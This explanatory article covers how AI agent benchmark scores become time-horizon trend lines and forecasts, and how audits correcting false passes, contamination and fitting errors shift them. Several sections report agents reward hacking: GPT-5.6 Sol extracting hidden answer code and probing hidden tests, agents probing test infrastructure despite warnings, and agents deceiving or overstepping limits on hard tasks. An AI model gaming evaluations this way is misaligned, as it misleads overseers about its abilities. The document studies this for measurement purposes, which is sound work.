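# Revising agent capability trend lines after benchmark audits

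## How agent scores become a trend line and a forecast

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results, edit files and try again until it submits an answer or exhausts its budget. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Much of the public argument about the speed of AI progress rests on charts of benchmark results against model release dates, with a line through the points. Extending the line gives a forecast of when agents will manage tasks of a given size.

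Some benchmark results turn out to be wrong. A benchmark audit checks, after publication, whether the recorded passes and failures reflect what the agents did. An audit that changes scores may also change the trend line and the forecast based on it. The size of the change depends on the steps used to get from individual attempts to a forecast date.

The best-known trend line of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The first version of the paper appeared in March 2025 as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Forecasters quickly adopted the method. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, called it "the best benchmark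 currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### From a run to a success rate

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. In one of METR's tasks, the agent must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. The task takes a skilled human about 56 minutes. When the agent submits its script, a grader marks the run as passed or failed. A grader can be a person or a program, and METR's suite uses programs. Some of these programs return a score instead, and METR sets the threshold for passing. For most such tasks, the threshold is the target given to the human testers. For RE-Bench, a handful of machine-learning research problems, it is the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours.

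Graders make two kinds of error. A false pass is a run marked as passed although the agent did not do the task as intended, and a false failure is a run marked as failed although the work was correct. A false pass enters the data as a one and a false failure as a zero, just as correctly graded passes and failures do.

Agents can behave differently from one attempt to the next, so METR repeats each task. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, and an agent that passed six of eight runs had a 75% success rate on that task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which uses six runs per task, or roughly a thousand per model. Language models, keyword searches and staff then flag runs that look like cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before METR publishes anything. An audit addresses problems that this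 kind of review missed, or benchmarks that never had one.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Average success rates make a poor trend line over a span of years. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, explains that the tasks in a benchmark tend to be of similar difficulty, so models first fail nearly all of them and some time later pass nearly all of them. The benchmark is then saturated, and its scores no longer separate the best models. Some benchmarks saturate below 100%, at a "noise ceiling" caused by errors in the benchmark itself. METR wanted a vertical axis long enough to fit both a 2019 model and a 2025 model, so it chose human working time.

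To give each task in the suite a length, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, then took the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. The lengths run from one second to 30 hours. Where no human attempt succeeded, researchers estimated the length, and this happens most often with the longest tasks. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The lengths reflect how long a task takes a competent newcomer, and people who already know the code can be much faster. On a few real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

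For each agent METR then fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of passing it:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent passes the task, and t is the task's length, measured in skilled human working time. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 and turns zero into one half. The fit estimates β and h for each agent. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, whatever the value of β. The 50% time horizon is therefore the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of passing is 50%.

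A small invented case shows how to read off h. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on four-hour (240-minute) tasks. Turning the formula round, the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), must equal β(log h − log t). The odds are 4 to 1 for the short tasks and 1 to 4 for the long ones, which gives two equations:

1.39 = β(log h − log 15)

−1.39 = β(log h − log 240)

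Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 240-minute tasks. A logistic curve sets the log odds of success on a task of t minutes equal to β(log h − log t), where h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The two success rates give two equations, log 4 = β(log h − log 15) and −log 4 = β(log h − log 240). Adding them makes the left side zero, so log h lies halfway between log 15 and log 240, and h = √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. Subtracting the second from the first gives β = 1. The agent therefore has a time horizon of one hour, although it never attempted a one-hour task. The same curve predicts that it would succeed on a two-hour task one time in three.

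Real data include many more tasks, and no curve passes through all the points. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives each task from a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the fit. METR (2026) gives the full likelihood in a March post on its modelling assumptions.

Agents usually finish the tasks they pass much faster than people do, so the time horizon is not how long an agent can work unattended, though readers often misread it that way. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon applies only to the kind of work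 in the suite. In a note on the limits of the method, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when agents have to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR also stresses the error bars in that note. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### From horizons to a line and a date

The trend line includes only models that were the best available at release, and plots each one's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long. On an ordinary axis that fits both, most of the models between them would be crowded near zero. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from one hour to two. Growth by a constant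 factor per year then appears as a straight line.

The doubling time is how long the fitted horizon of the best models takes to double. If the line is log h = a + b × date, the doubling time is log 2 divided by b, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

The original March 2025 result, based on about 170 tasks, showed the time horizon doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. The revised paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Later estimates are shorter; METR's January 2026 revision gave 131 days for models released since 2023. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the horizon of any one model, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon.

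However, equal steps on the axis are not necessarily equal steps in ability. The formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs a far smaller gain in ability to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

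Forecasters turn the trend line into a date by counting the doublings needed to reach a milestone and multiplying by the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues chose a month of human work, 167 hours, as their milestone. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and 167 hours is about 257 times that, or eight doublings. At 218 days per doubling, the figure they use in this illustration, the milestone arrives 4.8 years after o1's release. Their fuller analysis gives a central estimate of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval doesn't account for future changes in the trend or for whether the tasks resemble real work, and Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to these two factors.

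In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 was then at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by year's end, which Cotra raised to allow for a possible speed-up. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too low. The new estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks left that the model could not do. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

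### The percentage line

The other common chart plots the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues each agent solves against the agent's release date, and needs no curve fitting. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real issues from large open-source Python projects such as django and matplotlib. The agent receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a fix, which is then checked by running a set of tests.

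Forecasters have used this line too. In August 2025, Aaron Staley, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), compared it with the AI 2027 scenario. The best score had risen from about 64% in April, when the scenario came out, to 75%, but the scenario's trend required 85% by the end of August.

That comparison makes sense because both numbers are below 100. If a gain of eleven points in four months continues in a straight line, the score reaches 100% in May 2026 and 110% by that autumn, which is impossible. An S-shaped curve avoids this by flattening out, but it can then forecast only when the benchmark will stop being informative, because two models of very different ability may both score 97%.

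Using estimates of how long each issue takes a human avoids the score ceiling for a while. Kwa and colleagues did this with the time estimates that come with SWE-bench Verified, and found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on their own suite for 2024 models. They suspect the line is steeper because the estimates understate how long people new to the code need for the easiest issues, which shortens the horizons of weaker models.

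### What an audit can find

Of the five kinds of audit findings, cheating has drawn the most attention lately. An agent cheats (many researchers say "reward hacks") when it raises its score by exploiting the test environment or using a forbidden method instead of doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model completed one task by extracting hidden source code that set out the expected answer, which a grader that checks only the answer would record as a pass.

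Weak tests produce false passes even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts a list of names, and no name appears twice in any test list. A program that deletes repeated names will pass.

Broken tasks can fail correct work. For example, a hidden test may call a function by a name that the instructions never mention, so only an agent that guesses the name can pass. METR changed or removed tasks in its January 2026 revision partly because of confusing descriptions and faulty scoring. Even a few such tasks matter a great deal when measuring high reliability. METR notes that if they cap every model's success rate at 98%, every model's estimated 99% time horizon is zero.

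Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's tasks or answers. A model trained on the published fix for a software bug can reproduce it from memory. The grader is right to accept a working fix, but the pass is poor evidence that the model could repair a bug it had never seen. Contamination is hard to prove. METR recalculated its time horizons in March 2026 without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and most changed by 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic replied that it had not trained on those tasks, and almost all of the gap came from a few optimisation problems of a type the model does well on elsewhere. METR thinks a handful of tasks can swing the result, which seems a likelier explanation than contamination.

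A mistake in the analysis can move the trend line even if every score is correct. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program penalized steep curves, a technique called regularization, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and tended to lengthen those of weak models, so the two ends of the trend line moved in opposite directions.

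## When a wrong score changes the rate of progress and when it changes only the level

METR's regularization mistake moved the two ends of its trend line in opposite directions, so fixing it changed the slope. Other mistakes raise every model's horizon by the same proportion, and fixing those lowers the line without changing its slope. Forecasters need to know which kind of mistake an audit has found, because lowering the line delays every forecast milestone by the same number of months, while changing the slope shifts distant milestones more than near ones.

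### The overstatement factor

The overstatement factor, F, is a model's reported time horizon divided by its corrected one. If an audit cuts a 12-hour horizon to six hours, F is 2. The reported horizon is therefore the corrected horizon multiplied by F, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log₂(reported horizon) = log₂(corrected horizon) + log₂ F

On a base-2 logarithmic axis, one unit is one doubling. If false passes have doubled the measured horizon of every model on the chart, every point is one unit too high. Correcting the scores moves the whole line down by one unit and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

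The slope changes only if F differs between older and newer models. Let D be the reported doubling time in months, so that the reported line climbs 1/D doublings a month. Let g be the monthly growth of log₂ F, which is the part of that climb that comes from the error. The corrected line climbs by the difference, and the corrected doubling time is

D′ = 1/(1/D − g)

A positive g means newer scores are more inflated than older ones and progress is slower than the chart suggests. A negative g means the opposite. It can arise when broken tasks mark correct work as wrong and the newest models produce most of that work.

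An error has to grow quickly to cancel a steep trend. If the reported doubling time is four months, F, the ratio of reported to corrected horizons, would have to rise from 1 to 64 over two years to account for all the apparent progress. For the true rate to be half the reported one, F would have to rise from 1 to 8 in that time. METR's fix for the regularization mistake cut recent horizons by at most 20%, so F was at most 1.25. If an error of that size had built up evenly over two years, correcting it would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about 4.2 months.

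### Months until a milestone

Let T be the target horizon and R the reported horizon of the newest model. Before any correction, the target is D × log₂(T/R) months away. After the correction the wait is

months to target = D′ × (log₂(T/R) + log₂ F)

where F is the factor for the newest model. If F is the same for all models, D′ equals D and the milestone moves back by D × log₂ F months.

This example uses a reported horizon of 12 hours that doubles every four months, which is close to METR's figures for early 2026. The target is 167 hours, the month of work that Kwa and colleagues chose. That is 13.9 times the reported horizon, or 3.8 doublings away.

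| Error in the reported horizons | Corrected horizon now | Doubling time | Months to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 4 months | 15.2 |
| Twofold for every model | 6 hours | 4 months | 19.2 |
| Grew from none to twofold over the past 24 months | 6 hours | 4.8 months | 23.0 |

In the last row, log₂ F has grown by 1 in 24 months, so g is 1/24 and D′ is 1/(1/4 − 1/24), or 4.8 months. The newest model has the same corrected horizon as in the row above, but the slower doubling puts the target almost four months further away than in that row. For a target of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the slower doubling would add nearly seven months, and the lower starting point would still add four months.

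METR relied on the constant case when it first presented its trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* argued that the forecasts were fairly robust because even a tenfold error in the measurements would change arrival times by only about two years. The formula gives a similar result, since a tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. At four months each they take 13, so the same error shifts arrival times less now that the trend is steeper. This argument applies only when the error is the same for all the models.

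It also assumes a straight trend line. The post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four trend shapes to METR's data and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. On a curved trend, a constant F delays the milestone by the time the reported curve takes to climb from T to F times T. If growth is speeding up, that delay is shorter than the one calculated from today's doubling time.

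### Errors that grow with release date

*Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) sets out the standard result that purely random error in the dependent variable leaves the estimated slope right on average in a large enough sample, while error with a pattern can bias it. On a time-horizon chart, the dependent variable is the logarithm of the horizon, plotted against known release dates. Errors that vary randomly from model to model therefore only make the slope less certain, but errors that correlate with release date bias it.

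Random error at an earlier step can turn into error of this second kind. In its March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that only 80% of its researchers' guesses at task length fall within a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks look very long because someone guessed too high, so the lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated. Only the strongest models have horizons that depend on those tasks. To correct for this, METR added simulated noise to the lengths and extrapolated back to zero noise. The adjustment made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

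How much such an error matters depends on the range of task lengths the trend line covers. In its January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) argues that errors correlated with task length would barely affect the long-run doubling time, because the lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the overstatement grew steadily from nothing on the shortest tasks to twofold on the longest, correcting it would remove one of those 13 doublings, and a seven-month doubling time would become about 7.6 months.

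In the same note, Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher, worries that because so few of the longer tasks have measured human times, a systematic error in their lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which is one doubling every 3.5 months. If a twofold overstatement arose during that period, the real growth was threefold, or one doubling every 5.7 months. Such an error could account for much of the apparent acceleration, even though it would barely change the growth rate measured over six years.

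Cheating may be becoming more common too. METR detected a higher rate of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with ReAct, its usual agent software. But one model is weak evidence of a trend, and METR believes that prompts and exact task wording also affect the rate. A change of prompt between two evaluations could therefore be mistaken for a change in the models.

Economists have debated a similar question about productivity. Growth in US business-sector labour productivity slowed from 3.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.4% in 2004–14, and some economists suspected that official statistics were missing the gains from new digital products. Brookings' *The productivity slump—fact or fiction* points out that mismeasurement, however large today, could explain the slowdown only if it had increased. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States have a productivity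 slowdown or a measurement problem?*, found that it had worsened for some kinds of IT hardware. But American factories made more of that hardware in the earlier period, so the effect on total productivity was larger then, and correcting for it made the slowdown in labour productivity larger.

Benchmark audits can run into the same complication: a rising rate of false passes does not guarantee a rising F, because the effect of a false pass on the horizon depends on the task. In one test, METR counted every Claude Opus 4.6 run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a pass. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. False passes on very short tasks can thus lower a strong model's horizon. An auditor therefore has to refit the curve to find F, since a count of false passes is not enough.

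### The pull of the newest model

Sometimes the audit finds a problem with a single model, usually the latest. Points at the ends of a fitted line have the most influence on its slope, and a point exactly in the middle has none. For n models released s months apart, overstating only the newest by a factor F raises the fitted slope by

6 log₂ F / (s n(n + 1))

doublings a month. The n(n + 1) in the denominator means that the effect shrinks quickly as models are added.

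Suppose ten models released three months apart lie exactly on a line with a four-month doubling time, and an audit halves the last model's horizon. The fitted slope falls by 6/330, or 0.018, from 0.25 doublings a month to 0.232, and the doubling time becomes 4.3 months. The same correction has a larger effect on a trend with fewer models: the doubling time becomes 4.7 months with seven models, 6.7 with four, and 12 with three. Kwa and colleagues said they had low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models.

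The milestone date also depends on the forecast's starting point. In the ten-model case, the fitted line's value at the last release date drops from 12 hours to 9.4, about a third of a doubling. A forecast that starts from the corrected line reaches 167 hours in 17.9 months, while one that starts from the newest model's own corrected horizon of six hours takes 20.7 months.

Researchers can test for this kind of dependence before an audit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes on four measures of AI capability, including METR's time horizon. It also dropped single observations or blocks of them from each measure to check whether a different shape would then predict best. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the general conclusion held across four ways of preparing the data.

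A frontier chart normally includes a model only if it beats every earlier one, so an inflated score can both put one point too high and keep later models with accurate scores off the chart. After correcting scores, the reviser has to work out again which models were at the frontier. One of Epoch AI's alternatives avoids this problem by using all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.

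### Why percentage scores behave differently

Subtracting the same number of points from every model's percentage score lowers the trend line without changing its slope. But the same number of false passes distorts a capability estimate more near 100% than near 50%, so the error can still affect the estimated rate of progress.

Suppose five of every hundred runs are false passes. A model reported at 50% then has a true score of 45%, and a model reported at 95% has a true score of 90%. The first model fails a tenth more often than reported, while the second fails twice as often. The correction lowers the odds of passing (the ratio of passes to failures) from 1 to 0.82 for the first model and from 19 to 9 for the second. The natural logarithm of the odds falls by 0.20 for the first model and by 0.75, nearly four times as much, for the second.

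Log-odds are the better scale for comparing such errors because they have no ceiling and the time-horizon curve already uses them. If all the tasks in a benchmark have the same length and the curve's steepness, β, is 1, overstating the odds by some factor overstates the horizon by the same factor. Five points of false passes then inflate the horizon by 22% for a model with a reported score of 50%, and by a factor of 2.1 for one at 95%. If reported scores rose from 50% to 95% over two years, correcting this constant five-point error would change the slope, lengthening the implied doubling time from 5.6 months to 6.9 months.

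False passes can add fewer points to a score as models improve, because better models produce fewer wrong solutions for the tests to accept. Suppose weak tests accept one in ten wrong solutions. A model that correctly solves 50% of tasks will score 55%, and one that correctly solves 90% will score 91%. This inflates the first model's odds of success by 22% but the second's by only 12%, so the reported trend line is too shallow. The direction of the correction depends on how false passes arise, which the auditor has to determine from the runs.

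### Which models to check

Audits are easiest to do on recent models because older ones go out of service. When METR moved to its enlarged suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Correcting only the models that are still available can make the rate of progress appear to change when it hasn't.

If false passes doubled the horizons of all ten models, spaced three months apart as before, the reported doubling time of four months is still correct. An auditor who checks and halves only the newest three horizons will instead get 4.8 months. The earlier example, where the error really had grown, gave the same result, so nobody could tell from the corrected chart which case applied. If the older models' scores are inflated too, auditing only the new ones makes progress look slower than it was.

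Health surveys provide a real example of the same bias, in the opposite direction. People tend to overstate their height and understate their weight, so surveys that rely on their answers underestimate body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared). Hayes, Clarke and Lung (2011), in *Change in bias in self-reported body mass index in Australia*, compared people's answers with measurements from two periods and found that the underestimate had roughly halved. The table applies four possible corrections to the study's averages for men.

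| Correction | BMI in 1995 | BMI in 2007–08 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.59 | 26.99 | 1.40 |
| Newer survey only | 25.59 | 27.60 | 2.01 |
| Newer survey's correction added to both | 26.20 | 27.60 | 1.40 |
| Each survey by its own error | 26.77 | 27.60 | 0.83 |

Correcting only the newer survey gives the right figure for 2007–08 but the worst estimate of the rise, well over twice the measured one. Applying the newer survey's correction to both years estimates the rise no better than leaving the data alone. Hayes and colleagues warn that correction equations derived from the 2007–08 data may not carry over to earlier surveys. There is also no general rule for how such errors change over time. Research cited by Hayes and colleagues found that the gap between reported and measured values stayed steady over several decades in the United States but grew in Canada.

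A reviser with time to audit only two models should therefore choose one old and one new. Suppose the audits show that F rose from 1 to 2 between models released 24 months apart, and that each estimate of F could be off by about 19%, or a quarter of a doubling. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in g is about 0.015 doublings a month, and the correction changes a reported doubling time of four months to between 4.5 and 5.2 months. If the models were released only six months apart, the uncertainty in g would be four times as large, and the audits could not distinguish an F that doubles every 24 months from a constant F.

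Sometimes an old model can no longer be run and nobody kept its transcripts, so the reviser knows F only for the newest model and has to assume values for the rest. In the worked example, F is 2 for the newest model. If F was between 1 and 2 for the oldest model and changed steadily in between, the corrected doubling time is 4 to 4.8 months and the 167-hour target is 19 to 23 months away. If the old scores were more inflated than the new ones, the target is less than 19 months away.

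## Rescoring runs in which the agent cheated

When an agent has cheated, its overstatement factor depends on how the cheated runs should have been scored. Before METR publishes a time horizon, its reviewers rescore the flagged runs, and it then fits the curve to the new scores. It usually counts a cheated run as a failure. METR says a whole evaluation takes one to two weeks or more.

Whether a method counts as cheating can depend on how the task is worded. An agent that looks up a published solution has cheated if the instructions prohibited searching the web, but the case is less clear if they didn't mention it. Two auditors can therefore report different cheating rates for the same behaviour.

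Having several reviewers helps clear agents that the software wrongly flagged, but it doesn't help catch cheating in unflagged runs, because the reviewers never read those runs.

### What a cheated run should count for

Suppose an agent attempts a task several times, with s honest passes, f failures and c passes obtained by cheating. Let q be the chance that it would have passed those c runs if cheating had been impossible. Its honest success rate is then

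(s + qc) / (s + f + c)

Nobody observes q directly, so each way of scoring the cheated runs involves an assumption about it.

Counting runs in which the agent cheated as failures sets q, the fraction of those runs it could have passed without cheating, to 0. This makes the success rate too low if the agent could have passed any of them. Counting them as passes sets q to 1, which makes the success rate too high unless the agent could have passed them all.

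Discarding the cheated runs leaves a success rate of s/(s + f), where s and f are the numbers of honest successes and failures. This assumes the agent would have done as well in the discarded runs as it did in the others. Whether the resulting rate is too high or too low depends on why the agent cheats. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived or overstepped their limits to complete the task, or to appear to. If agents cheat mostly when they are stuck, they would have failed most of the discarded runs, and discarding them makes the success rate too high. Discarding introduces little error if an agent cheats whenever it notices an easy route, because q, its chance of succeeding in those runs without cheating, may be close to its success rate in the others.

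The remaining option is to repair the task so that the cheat no longer works, then run the agent again. This replaces the assumption about q with a measurement, but only if the model is still available and the repair doesn't change the task's difficulty or leave another way to cheat. Repeating a run without a repair until the agent doesn't cheat gives the same answer, on average, as discarding the runs in which it cheated, because both methods keep only the runs without cheating.

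An easier repair is to tell the agent not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks, using three prompts. The first had no warning, the second told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer, and the third, the harshest, listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% without a warning to 8.5% with the harshest prompt. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under that prompt, and four models cheated more with a warning than without one. With warnings, cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. A warning is therefore a poor substitute for closing the loophole.

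An invented example shows how much the treatment of cheated runs can change a time horizon. An agent passes 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks without cheating. Its 60 runs on 16-hour tasks are 6 honest passes, 24 failures and 30 cheated passes. Because there are only two task lengths, the fitted curve goes exactly through both success rates.

| Treatment of the 30 cheated passes | Value of q | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
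|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failed | 0 | 10% | 2.9 hours |
| Discard | 0.2 | 20% | 4 hours |
| Repair and rerun, with 15 honest passes | 0.5 | 35% | 6.8 hours |
| Count as passed | 1 | 60% | 50 hours |

In the last row, the agent passes more than half of its runs on the longest tasks, so the curve reaches 50% only at task lengths beyond those tested. The 50-hour figure is an extrapolation from tasks no longer than 16 hours.

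Counting cheated runs as failures usually gives the shortest horizon, but it can lengthen a strong model's horizon when the cheated runs were passes on very short tasks, because the added failures can make the fitted curve shallower. METR saw the opposite effect in a test with Claude Opus 4.6, where extra passes on very short tasks cut the horizon from 12 hours to nine.

### The three horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

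How cheating runs were scored mattered more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any earlier model with published figures. METR evaluated the model in June 2026 and reported results under each of three scoring methods.

| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the usual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failed (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1 |
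| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 6.3 |
| Count as passed | over 270 hours | not given | at least 24 |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the usual rule for scoring runs with cheating puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, GPT-5.6 could do work that would take a person nearly seven weeks full-time.

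The longest tasks in METR's suite take about 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation. The fitted curve always falls as tasks get longer, so the predicted success rate was still above 50% at 30 hours and, as in the invented example, reaches 50% far outside the data. METR already considers the suite unreliable above 16 hours.

Discarding the cheated runs has a different problem, which is that it left METR with no data for several long tasks. If the agent cheats in all six of its runs at a task, the task drops out of the analysis. In a logistic fit, the information one run gives about the curve's position is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.05 when p is 95%, so a run on a task the agent passes half the time gives about five times as much information as a run on a task it nearly always passes. For a strong model, only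 the long tasks are that uncertain, and the suite has few of them. Without them, the analyst knows that the model does well on shorter tasks but has little evidence of where it starts to fail. The interval from 13 to 11,400 hours covers almost ten doublings, compared with three for the usual rule.

The narrower interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if cheated runs should count as failures. The estimates from both other treatments lie well above its upper limit of 40 hours. A chart that shows only the usual estimate and its error bar therefore leaves out the largest source of uncertainty about this model, which is how to score the cheated runs.

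Examining the runs might narrow the range. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. A program written with that knowledge may still work, and the agent might have written it without the help. In another task, the model extracted the expected answer, which doesn't show whether it could have worked the answer out. A reviewer could also check whether the agent had tried and failed to do the task honestly before it cheated. If it had, q is probably close to zero for that run. If it cheated straight away, only a repaired task can settle the question.

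How one model's cheated runs are scored can noticeably change the trend. In the earlier example, ten models released three months apart had a doubling time of four months. If the last were a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, scored by the usual rule, discarding its cheated runs instead would multiply its horizon by 6.3 and shorten the fitted doubling time to about 3.4 months, with the other nine models' scores unchanged. Counting those runs as passes would shorten the doubling time to 3.0 months.

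### Judging a measurement by the trend

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research.

When a measurement could mean anything from 11 to 270 hours, it is reasonable to give years of earlier data a lot of weight in judging risk. But a forecaster can't then plot the model near the trend line and count it as further evidence for the trend, because the estimate already relies on the trend. If evaluators resolved every ambiguous measurement this way, the line would stay straight whatever the models could do. A real jump in ability would look like only a cheating problem if the model also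 cheated a lot.

The trend also can't show whether runs with cheating should be counted as failures or discarded. METR calculated in January that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, the best model four months after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours should have had a horizon of about 19 hours, or 23 hours at the faster rate since 2023. Reaching 270 hours would have taken 4.5 doublings in those four months, roughly one every four weeks, so anyone who trusts the trend will reject that figure. But both 19 and 23 hours lie within the interval from counting the runs as failures and the interval from discarding them.

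The other benchmark scores are better evidence, since they don't depend on the trend. Undetected cheating would tend to raise them, so it is unlikely to explain why a model's scores look unremarkable, unless it inflated rival models' scores even more. The main weakness of these scores is that OpenAI supplied them. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. METR said this review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

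To test the trend, a forecaster could fit the line without GPT-5.6 Sol and then check whether evidence from other benchmarks puts the model near the extrapolated value. The forecaster could also fit the line twice, with the model at 11.3 hours and at 270 hours, and report both results. Repairing the long tasks on which the model cheated and rerunning them would reduce the uncertainty more than either option. At six runs per task, this would take far fewer runs than the roughly one thousand in a full evaluation.

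### Whether the gap between treatments has grown

METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to its chart in April 2026, about eleven weeks before it reported on GPT-5.6 Sol. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives GPT-5.4's horizon as about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. The article is labelled as AI-generated and relays an observer's account of METR's results, so these numbers are less reliable than those for GPT-5.6 Sol.

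If the reported figures are right, counting the cheated runs as passes instead of failures raised GPT-5.4's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 (1.2 doublings) and GPT-5.6 Sol's by a factor of at least 24 (4.6 doublings). The gap between the two scoring methods grew by more than three doublings from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the horizon under METR's usual rule grew by only one.

That doesn't mean cheating became ten times as common, because the gap also depends on how close a model is to the top of the suite. In the invented example, raising the success rate on 16-hour tasks by 15 percentage points, from 10% to 25%, lengthens the horizon from 2.9 hours to 4.7. The same increase from 45% to 60% lengthens it from 11 hours to 50. The same number of cheated passes can therefore produce a much larger gap for a better model, because its curve no longer falls to 50% within the suite's range of task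 lengths.

This makes comparisons with 2025 difficult. In June 2025, METR was already reporting "increasingly clear examples" of models cheating on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. But GPT-5, which METR measured that August, had a horizon of just over two hours, and METR later measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. Both horizons were far shorter than the longest tasks, so even frequent cheating would probably have produced a smaller gap than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

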